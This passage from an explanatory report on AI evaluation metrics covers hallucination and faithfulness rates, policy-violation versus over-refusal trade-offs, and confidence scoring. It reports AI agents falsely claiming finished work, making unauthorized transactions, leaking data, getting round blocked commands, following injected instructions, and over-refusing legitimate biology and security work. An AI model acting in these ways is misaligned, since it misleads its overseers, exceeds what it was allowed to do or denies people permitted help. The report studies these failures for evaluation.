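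A low rate is just as easy to misread, because a model can have one and still get most of its answers wrong. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lower rates in the test. GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. Haiku abstained far more often, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right. The researchers suggest that models that abstain often suit products with a search tool, where an abstention can trigger a search.

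The net score has its own weakness, because a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that no model came close to abstaining on every question, and the most cautious attempted 42% of them.

Recent releases show why a change in the hallucination rate should be read alongside the other figures. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the original questions, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Fable 5. Although the hallucination rate rose nine points, wrong answers as a share of all questions rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Right answers rose by the same 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well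 below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Both could rise only because Opus 5 also answered more questions correctly.

GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) summarized this as hallucinating half as much. That summary is fair, because Astra failed to answer correctly less often than Sol and made up an answer in a smaller share of those cases.

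Some of these scores include another model's answers, as Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional does. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that in its test of Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions as a fallback. The newer scores for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also include a fallback.

### Long answers

A long answer may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false. To measure its errors, a tester separates the claims, looks for evidence on each one, labels them and combines the labels into a rate.

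A hallucination rate depends on how the tester counts errors. The response "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1935" contains four claims, about her birthplace, birth year, prizes and year of death. Only the last is false, since she died in 1934. The error rate is 25% if the tester counts claims and 100% if the tester counts responses with any error. Treating her birthplace and birth year as one claim would raise the claim-level rate to 33%. The tester also needs a rule for claims that no source confirms or refutes, because counting them as false raises the rate and leaving them out may hide fabrications.

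Many testers would also want to separate minor errors, such as a death date that is off by a year, from errors that could hurt someone. In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts from real ChatGPT use, with web browsing enabled. It reported the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error. It also counted the correct claims in each response.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
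|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The number of correct claims helps to detect a model that lowers its error rates by saying less, which can also make it less useful. In this evaluation, gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking made 6% fewer than o3. Shorter answers leave less room for a major error, so they may explain a little of the drop in the share of responses with a major error, but they cannot explain why the share of wrong claims also fell.

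The size of gpt-5-thinking's improvement over o3 depends on whether the hallucination rate is measured by claims or by responses. The rate for o3 is 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking by claims and 4.6 times by responses. Compared with GPT-4o, o3 is slightly better by claims but slightly worse by responses.

For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of responses contained a major error. These rates are surprisingly close, given that each response made seven or eight claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. Most of the wrong claims must therefore have been minor, or clustered in a few responses. The difference matters to users because a few answers full of errors could mislead someone badly, while minor errors spread over many answers are a nuisance.

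Citations need to be checked both for whether the source exists and for whether it supports the claim, and the HalluHard test measures these separately. The Decoder reports that on research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate of content the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, the model mostly stopped inventing papers, but it still often attributed claims to real papers that did not contain them. A tester who only checked that the links worked would miss most of the remaining errors.

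HalluHard also found that more reasoning did not always reduce hallucinations. Models that reasoned for longer wrote longer answers with more claims, so they had more chances to be wrong. This is another reason to report the number of claims alongside the error rate.

### Errors that users had flagged

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used prompts from past conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, whereas the GPT-5 prompts came from ordinary use. One Astra metric also counts a response as a failure if it contains any error, while the GPT-5 chart counts only responses with a major error. The 4.8% rate for gpt-5-thinking therefore can't be used as a baseline for Astra.

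The other Astra metric is the share of responses that repeat the flagged error. It is easier to grade because the grader knows what to look for, and it shows whether OpenAI has fixed known mistakes. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the conversations probably contain too few of the errors that are hardest to spot, which may be the most harmful. Neither metric gives credit for correct content, so a model could improve on both by writing less.

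OpenAI reports that Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on these conversations and is much less likely to repeat the flagged errors. The improvement is largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least, so customers who use maximum effort should expect a smaller gain.

### Faithfulness to supplied material

When a model summarizes a report or answers questions about a contract, the user usually wants to know what the document contains. The test is then whether the response is faithful to the document, even where the document is wrong. If a report misstates a company's revenue and the model's summary gives the correct figure without comment, the summary is true but unfaithful.

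Testers can apply a loose or a strict standard when they check a claim against a source document. Under the loose standard, the claim fails only if it contradicts the document. Under the strict standard, it also fails if the document does not support it. An invented detail about something the document never mentions therefore fails only under the strict standard.

Artificial Analysis runs several document-based tests, which differ in how well they detect invented information. In Harvey LAB-AA, agents draft legal documents from a file of source material. A panel of three language models grades each draft, and a task scores zero if the draft contains any material hallucination. This suits legal work, where one invented fact can ruin a document. But the final score does not show whether an agent failed by inventing something or by leaving something out.

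GDP.pdf tests reasoning over long professional documents, but its grader sees only the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, not the document. It will miss any fabricated claim that no criterion covers. Graders for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, cannot open the cited files, so Artificial Analysis instructs them to judge whether citations are present, specific and well formed. An agent could score well on either test and still misrepresent its sources.

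Models also describe material they never received. If an attachment fails to upload and the model summarizes it anyway, the summary is an input hallucination. Testers measure this by removing a file or disabling a tool and checking whether the model's response mentions the problem. The model can fail in every run, so the rate's denominator is the number of runs.

In an OpenAI test where the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. A ratio is a poor guide to risk without the rates themselves, because a tenfold difference could mean 50% versus 5% or 1% versus 0.1%.

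An agent may also claim to have done work it never did. If it reports that all tests pass, a grader can check the logged commands for a test run. OpenAI measures how often its models make misleading statements in the final message of a coding task, including false reports of completed actions, checks, and work still running in the background. Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra at maximum effort. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that its products use to discourage dishonesty, so it does not expect the rates to match those in real use.

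OpenAI puts both tests under deception in the alignment chapter of the Astra card, not in the chapter on hallucinations. To the user, a false report of finished work and a wrong date are both false statements presented as fact, though they may have different causes. A reader who looks only at the hallucination chapter will miss the failures that matter most to people who use agents.

### How one rate can hide different errors

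A model that extracts clauses from contracts can invent a clause, miss one, or find the right one and get its content wrong. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) measured these errors separately. They gave four models 510 commercial contracts in which experts had marked 41 types of clause. For each type, each model had to extract the clause or state that the contract did not contain it. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the extracted text with the experts' version.

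The researchers calculated two hallucination rates. The first is the share of correctly located clauses whose content the model got wrong. The second is the number of those errors plus invented clauses, divided by everything the model reported as a clause. The table's counts are approximations derived from the published rates, which imply that the contract contained the clause in about 320 of every 1,000 cases.

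| Model | Correct clauses per 1,000 cases | Located, but content wrong | Invented | Missed | Error rate among located clauses | Error rate among all reported clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 151 | 156 | 130 | 14 | 50.9% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 137 | 147 | 80 | 37 | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 137 | 149 | 91 | 35 | 52.1% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 115 | 149 | 52 | 58 | 56.5% | 63.7% |

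Gemini 3 Flash has the best rate among located clauses and the worst among all reported clauses, because it reports clauses readily and so misses few but invents many. The four models are within about three points of each other on the broader rate, but Gemini invents two and a half times as many clauses as Llama and misses a quarter as many. A law firm that checks every extracted clause against the contract might prefer Gemini, because its lawyers can delete an invented clause more easily than they can find a missing one.

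Error rates also differ widely between types of clause, which the average doesn't show. All four models got the content wrong in 65% to 74% of the located clauses that set amounts or obligations, but in only 29% to 35% of those about dates and durations. A date is usually a single value to copy, while an obligation may have conditions, exceptions and a limited scope, all of which the model has to preserve. Since 27 of the 41 clause types concern obligations, the overall rate mostly reflects those. A firm that only wanted to track renewal dates would get a much lower error rate than the average.

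Two models with the same error rate can make opposite mistakes. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both get the content wrong in about 52% of located clauses, but GPT-5.2 added a condition that was not in the contract in 21.0% of its errors, while Qwen3-32B omitted one in 23.7% of its errors. Yadav and Gurugubelli's Risk Direction Index is the share of errors that add a condition minus the share that omit one. It is +0.161 for GPT-5.2 and −0.202 for Qwen3-32B. If a model drops "within 50 miles" from a non-compete clause, a lawyer reading the extract has no sign that anything is missing. An added condition is visible but can still do harm if nobody checks it. The index leaves out most errors, since 62% to 71% were about the scope of a clause and had no clear direction.

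The high error rates partly reflect strict grading. The grader had to reject an extract if any amount, date, exception or condition differed from the experts' version, so a 50% error rate does not mean half the extracts would mislead a lawyer. Strictness may also widen the gap between types of clause, because an obligation has more details that can fail to match. The researchers did not check the grader's labels against human judgments. The counts of invented and missed clauses are more reliable, because they depend only on whether the experts had marked a clause as present.

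Separate counts also make it easier to see what a fix has achieved. The researchers had several copies of a small model, Gemma 4, debate each extraction before accepting it. On 120 contracts, this lowered the error rate among all reported clauses from 64.8% to 58.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting invented clauses, which fell from 524 to 287. The number of located clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641.

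## How policy-violation rates are defined and measured

A grader labels a policy violation by comparing a response with rules that the developer wrote and can change. The same response may break one company's rules and comply with another's, so a violation rate measures how well a model follows one particular policy, and only indirectly how much harm it does.

### From a written rule to a label

A usage policy is usually too general for grading a model's responses. It might forbid helping people deceive customers without specifying whether a model may explain how fake reviews work. Developers therefore divide the policy into categories, write test prompts for each, and give the grader a rubric for deciding unclear cases.

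The rules can also depend on the user. OpenAI applies stricter limits to people it believes are under 18, in areas such as eating disorders, dangerous challenges and emotional reliance on the model. A romantic role-play that is allowed for an adult violates the policy for a 15-year-old, so the grader has to know which rules applied.

The hardest part of writing a rubric is deciding how to grade partial help. Suppose a model receives 100 requests, each for 20 fake reviews of a restaurant. The table shows the grades that the same replies would get under three rubrics.

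| What the model did | Replies | Only full help counts | Any fake review counts | Useful advice counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, or suggested asking real customers | 90 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Declined, then explained what makes a fake review convincing | 6 | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |
| Wrote two of the 20 reviews | 3 | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
| Wrote all 20 | 1 | Violation | Violation | Violation |
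| **Violation rate** | | **1%** | **4%** | **10%** |

Anthropic's new test of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, has 16 scenarios, each used for ten conversations. A simulated user reveals the deception gradually, and many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as editing copy or fixing code. The rubric is strict and counts partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful, even if the model stops before finishing the job. In one case, Fable 5.1 helped with the legitimate messages for a social media campaign but refused to help disguise the accounts as independent voices. Anthropic's policy experts cite this as good behavior, but a grader could reasonably ask whether the earlier help had already served the deception.

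Each of Anthropic's conversation tests has its own rubric, and the company warns against comparing scores across risk areas. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of child safety conversations and 60% of those about suicide and self-harm. The gap may only mean that the suicide and self-harm test has a stricter rubric or more difficult simulated users.

A violation rate also counts trivial and dangerous violations equally. Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 sometimes gave too much detail in child safety conversations when the user claimed a protective purpose. They judged that this detail would not meaningfully help an offender because it also appears in literature meant to protect children. A label of "appropriate" or "inappropriate" does not record that judgment of severity.

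### Reading violations and over-refusals together

A model can get a violation rate of zero by refusing every request, or an over-refusal rate of zero by answering every request. A developer can therefore improve either rate just by making the model more or less cautious. To show that the model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the developer has to improve one rate without worsening the other, which is called a Pareto improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was a Pareto improvement over the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models because it handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful on legitimate ones.

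The rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and its predecessor, Fable 5, show how the pair of figures can change what a reader concludes.

| Claude model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, API | 96.94% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

On claude.ai, the new model is as safe as the old one by this measure and refuses fewer harmless requests. On the API, its failure rate on harmful requests rose from 3.06% to 5.33%, with almost no benefit to users, because Fable 5 already refused only one harmless request in 10,000. The same rise might have been justified if refusals of harmless requests had fallen from 5% to zero.

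Whether fewer harmful responses are worth more needless refusals depends on how many of the requests are harmful. The claude.ai system prompt lowers Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests by 4.86 percentage points and raises its over-refusal rate by 0.34 points. Suppose users send 100,000 sensitive requests and 1% of them are harmful. At those rates, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful responses and cause about 337 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful response prevented. If half the requests were harmful, it would prevent 2,430 harmful responses and cause 170 needless refusals. A developer might accept either trade-off, but it can't tell which one it is making without knowing the share of requests that are harmful.

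It can also be unclear what counts as an over-refusal. Anthropic counts a benign prompt as refused if the model declined to engage with it, so a full answer that also lectures the user would presumably not count as a refusal. OpenAI says it also looks for excessive or judgmental caveats. A response can still be poor even if it neither violates policy nor over-refuses. The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental health tests measure only whether the model broke the policy, when he cares most about whether the response helped or harmed the user.

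### Three ways to report a rate

Anthropic reports absolute rates with confidence intervals. When it sent Fable 5.1 clearly harmful requests without a system prompt, 94.67% of responses did not facilitate harm, and about one in 19 did. Readers can compare this result with a limit, with other models' rates in the same table, and with the over-refusal rate on a matching set of prompts. But 94.67% is an average over 16 policy areas and seven languages, so it could hide a serious weakness in one of them. It also does not measure how often users send such requests.

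Absolute rates can be misleading when they come from different tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, four points higher than Fable 5.1's, but the Opus 4.1 test was only in English. It also probably left out illegal and controlled substances, the subject on which Fable 5.1 did worst. That category was added only with the later Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, a summary of part of that model's system card. The reasoning setting also matters at this level of precision. Opus 4.1 scored 99.06% with extended thinking and 98.45% without it.

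OpenAI tests its models on conversations it chose because earlier models handled them badly, and reports the share of responses that its policies allow. It used to call this measure "not_unsafe" and now calls it the safe completion rate. The rate can show whether a new model handles these hard cases better than the old one, but it is a poor guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A safe completion rate of 90% would not show that an OpenAI model is less safe than a Claude model with a harmless response rate of 95%, because the companies use different prompts, policies and graders.

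Google's model cards for Gemini report the change in violation rate from the previous model, in percentage points. This helps a customer who is happy with the old model decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't show the rate itself. A two-point fall could take the rate from 3% to 1%, which removes most violations, or from 40% to 38%, which removes few of them. Small changes can also add up. If the rate rose by one point in each of five releases, it would end up five points higher, though no single card would show more than a one-point rise. A reader could add up the changes only if Google had kept the test the same throughout.

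A developer could easily publish the old and new violation rates on both a broad set of prompts and a hard set, with an uncertainty interval for each rate. Readers could then calculate the change by subtraction.

### One reply, one conversation or many attempts

Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of conversations on the same subject. Both figures are for the API without a system prompt.

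A small part of the gap arises because one bad reply fails a whole conversation. If a conversation had ten replies and each had a 99.30% chance of being harmless, about 93% of conversations would pass. For only 60% to pass, about 5% of replies would have to fail. The conversations must therefore be harder per reply or graded more strictly. Policy experts at Anthropic write a persona, goals and tactics for each simulated user, which another Claude model plays. The experts who read the transcripts across all the policy areas found that Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it knew what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. A test of single requests cannot detect whether a model relaxes its earlier limits.

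Someone who is trying to misuse a model can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1%, that chance is about 14% for 15 attempts and 63% for 100, so a model that resists 99% of attacks offers little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

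The independence assumption, that the result of one attempt reveals nothing about the next, is often false. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average across 100 test scenarios. If every scenario has a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 15 attempts at each will succeed in about 14 scenarios. If attacks always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the attacker will succeed in only that one, however many attempts they make. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because a human attacker learns from each refusal and later attempts may be better than the first. Measuring repeated attempts directly is safest.

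OpenAI reports such a measurement for prompt injection, in which a web page, email or file contains malicious instructions meant to redirect an agent reading it. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks on agents that were writing code, using tools or operating a computer. It estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, these figures would imply success rates of about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt. The real averages are probably higher, since some scenarios are likely much easier to attack than others. The version of Astra that Gray Swan attacked had safeguards. If Sol lacked comparable ones, some of the improvement came from the safeguards and not from the model.

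OpenAI's own prompt-injection test counts single queries. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, compared with a factor of three in Gray Swan's test. The two results do not conflict, because the attacks were different. But a reader who saw only "up 3.6 points" for OpenAI's test and "down 18.5 points" for Gray Swan's would probably think Gray Swan's showed the larger relative improvement.

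In OpenAI's hardest jailbreak test, the attacker gets *n* attempts and can react to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This is the right measure when a single success is dangerous, as with help with a weapon. The rate per reply or per conversation is more useful to a customer who wants to know how often a chatbot will say something offensive to ordinary users.

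### What counts as a violation by an agent

In its office-software test, OpenAI grades an agent's actions as well as its words. It ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, the default instructions about when to ask for the user's approval.

| Share of cases with the outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
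| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

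The policy more than halves Sol's overall rate and cuts its rate of unauthorized transactions by about 80%. It makes much less difference to Astra, which does better without the policy than Sol does with it. This suggests that training has made Astra careful even without the policy, though OpenAI also trains the model to follow it. The results without the policy matter more for a company that writes its own instructions and might leave the policy out.

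Sol's rate for unauthorized transactions, 38.0%, is twice its overall rate. This would be impossible if both rates had the same denominator, so OpenAI must calculate the separate rates on different sets of cases, presumably those in which each kind of harm could happen. The overall rate then depends on how many cases of each kind the test contains, so adding more shopping tasks would raise Sol's overall rate even if its behavior stayed the same.

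The policy also changes how the models rank. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling model of Sol, has a higher overall rate than Sol without the policy (19.7% for Luna) but a lower one with it (7.2% for Luna).

An agent that did nothing would get 0% in every row. The table does not include the share of tasks each model completed, so a reader cannot rule out that Astra causes less harm partly because it gets less done. A completion rate would help reveal inaction in agents, much as the over-refusal rate reveals excessive caution in chatbots. OpenAI says that every task can be completed safely, so it could count how often each model does so.

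Deciding where a violation begins is also harder with agents. In one OpenAI test, an agent on a browsing task comes across a simulated message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol and Astra both found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol interacted with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra interacted with it in 27% and never followed them. Astra's violation rate is therefore 27% if interacting with the board counts as a violation, and zero if only following the instructions does.

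The wording of a restriction also affects the violation rate. When an automatic reviewer blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. When the obstacle was part of the working environment, such as an "access denied" error, the rates were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. OpenAI counts any attempt to defeat the spirit of the restriction as a failure. But an error message usually doesn't make clear whether the barrier is deliberate, and some users would want the agent to look for another way. Most of these cases were low-stakes, so the 64% includes a lot of behavior closer to excessive persistence than to sabotage.

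### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their main policy tests without the extra safeguards in their released products, such as classifiers, which are separate models that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. The results therefore leave out part of the system that users interact with. Safeguards can prevent violations the model would otherwise commit, but can also block requests it would rightly answer.

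Reported refusal rates for Fable 5 varied widely. In Anthropic's test without safeguards, it refused 0.01% of benign prompts on the API. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with safeguards on, the testing company Vals AI saw it refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that it refused about 35% of them and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Yet Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. These figures are compatible because each describes a different mix of requests, so a biologist might find the model useless for work even if an office worker never notices the safeguards.

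Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards to block some dual-use work and admitted that they would sometimes block harmless requests, so not every block is a mistake. Another Claude model answers the blocked requests, so Vals AI published two sets of scores. One includes the substitute's answers and shows what a customer receives. The other counts every refusal as a failure and shows how much Fable 5 itself contributed.

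Newer figures are harder to interpret. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Without a starting rate, a 55% cut could mean a fall from 4% of sessions to 1.8%, or from 0.4% to 0.18%. The drop also doesn't show whether the classifiers now block fewer harmless requests by mistake or miss more real misuse. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean they block fewer harmless requests.

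Testing a model only with safeguards on can hide a weakness in the model itself. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on requests related to biological misuse. Every version with full production safeguards refused every time, but an early version tested with the biological classifiers off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, even without the classifiers.

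The refusal rate with full safeguards was perfect both before and after the correction. Before the correction, however, the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals, and the model would have refused few of the requests that got past them. A developer needs the rate without safeguards to find this kind of weakness, and the rate with safeguards to estimate what users will experience.

### How to read the Fable 5.1 regression

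Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on the API was 2.3 percentage points lower than Fable 5's and 1.7 points lower than Opus 5's. A reader would need to know whether the drop is real, where it occurred and whom it affects before treating it as a decline in safety.

The drop to 94.67% is unlikely to be chance. The confidence intervals support this, and so do the separate results Anthropic lists in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Their rates on the API are 96.94% and 97.09%, a difference of 0.15 points, which is far smaller than the drop.

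Conservative grading explains part of the level but does not by itself explain the drop. Anthropic counts a response as a failure if the model refuses the explicit request but then gives related practical detail, as in the second row of the fake-review table. If it graded the older models the same way, Fable 5.1 must produce more of these responses. A more lenient rubric might shrink or remove the gap, since the extra failures seem to be mostly mild ones like these. Anthropic could check this by regrading both models' saved answers on a severity scale.

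Most of the gap with Opus 5 comes from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas had equal numbers of prompts, a 1.7-point overall gap would mean that Fable 5.1 scored at least 13 points lower than Opus 5 on illegal substances and, on average, less than one point lower in the other 15 areas. "Slightly worse overall" would then be misleading, because the model would be much worse in one area and about the same in most others. This result matters far more to a company that runs a drug advice service than to one that sells accounting software.

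The system prompt removes the drop for users of claude.ai. This shows that the model can follow the stricter standard when told to, and that Anthropic can correct the behavior without retraining. The system prompt does not help customers who build on the API and write their own instructions. For child safety, it raised the share of appropriate conversations from 84% to 100%, and Anthropic encourages API customers to add their own safety instructions in this area.

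Models released before and after Fable 5.1 also gave too much detail. Anthropic had already noted that Opus 5's responses tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, again had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, and Anthropic again attributes this mainly to requests about illegal substances. A flawed test could produce the same pattern if its rubric penalizes safety advice that a drug counselor would approve of. To determine whether the fault lies in the models or the test, someone with relevant expertise would have to read the failed responses and judge whether they would make a drug user safer.

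## What confidence scores are and how their accuracy is measured

In the invented test record, the grader gave its "violation" label a confidence of 0.71, and a human reviewer then overruled it. Even a well-calibrated grader would get about 29 of every 100 such labels wrong, so one mistake does not show that the score was too high. To find out, a developer has to compare many scores with the correct labels. The developer also needs to know where the scores came from, because the four common sources can give different scores for the same answer. All four work for a model's answers as well as for a grader's labels.

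### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get low products simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.71.

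The model already calculates token probabilities, so logging them takes almost no extra work. The log should hold each token's probability and the exact text that preceded the answer, because that text affects the score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took answers from five small open models and measured each answer's probability after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

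A token probability shows how likely the model was to write certain words, which is not quite the chance that the answer is right. A model that is sure of the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into another problem, caused by written reasoning, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. If the reasoning ends with "the answer should be C", the model is very likely to write C, however weak the reasoning was.

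Outsiders often cannot get token probabilities from the newest commercial models. Google added them to the Gemini API on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). When J_Kvt asked on Google's forum about their absence from newer models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intended. Anthropic has a service that lets programs written for OpenAI's API use Claude, but it ignores requests for token probabilities without giving an error (*OpenAI SDK compatibility*), so a tester might not notice until they found the log empty.

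According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, OpenAI's API rejects requests for token probabilities from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned probabilities when reasoning was switched off. GPT-6 Astra does not allow reasoning to be switched off, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, so customers probably cannot get token probabilities from it at all. These limits don't affect a developer that tests its own model, or anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

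### A percentage that the model states

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This uses a few extra tokens and works through any interface. The log should record the score, the wording of the request and the scale.

The log also needs to show whether the model gave its confidence score before or after reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) treats a score given before reasoning as an estimate of whether the model can solve the question, and one given afterward as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right.

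The confidence percentages that models state are coarse. They tend to cluster near the top of the scale, according to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). Models also often give round numbers. On one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the scores from models without built-in reasoning were multiples of 5%. If hundreds of answers all get "95%", reviewers cannot use the scores to decide which of them to check first.

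*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finer method that combines stated confidence with token probabilities. After the model writes "0.", the tester reads the probability of each possible next digit. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 8 counts as 0.85. If the model gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

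### Agreement among repeated answers

A tester can also get a score by asking the model the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. If seven of ten answers agree, the score is 0.7. Answers that differ only in wording should count as the same, so another model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.

The spread of answers over these groups is the semantic entropy. *HalluScan* (2026) calculates it as

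H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. With natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Entropy is not a probability, so it can rank answers by uncertainty but cannot be compared directly with accuracy. The share of answers in the largest group can.

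The log has to hold every sampled answer and its group. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights answers by their probability, so it also needs token probabilities. Sampling takes a lot of compute because the model has to write several answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of answers, so 10 answers make 45 pairs and 50 make 1,225. The method works with any model that accepts repeated requests, though Anthropic's compatibility service returns only one answer per request.

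Agreement between answers cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model has learned a wrong date and gives that date in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero.

### A classifier trained on the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can save them while the model answers questions with known answers, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them which answers are right. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that a probe can do this using activations saved after the model reads the question but before it begins to answer.

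A probe takes little compute to run, but each model needs its own, and training one usually requires many graded answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so repeated sampling is needed only for training. The log should record the score, the probe version and the part of the model the probe reads. Commercial APIs generally do not expose activations, so outsiders can use probes only on open-weight models.

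Probes are not always worth using. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that, in every model with more than 410 million, confidence calculated from the output detected hallucinations better than the probe did. However, the probe could give a warning before the model wrote anything. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes did little better than chance on kinds of questions absent from their training data. A developer would therefore have to test a probe on prompts like those its users send.

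### Four ways to measure a score's accuracy

Suppose a log contains n answers. Answer i has a confidence score pᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

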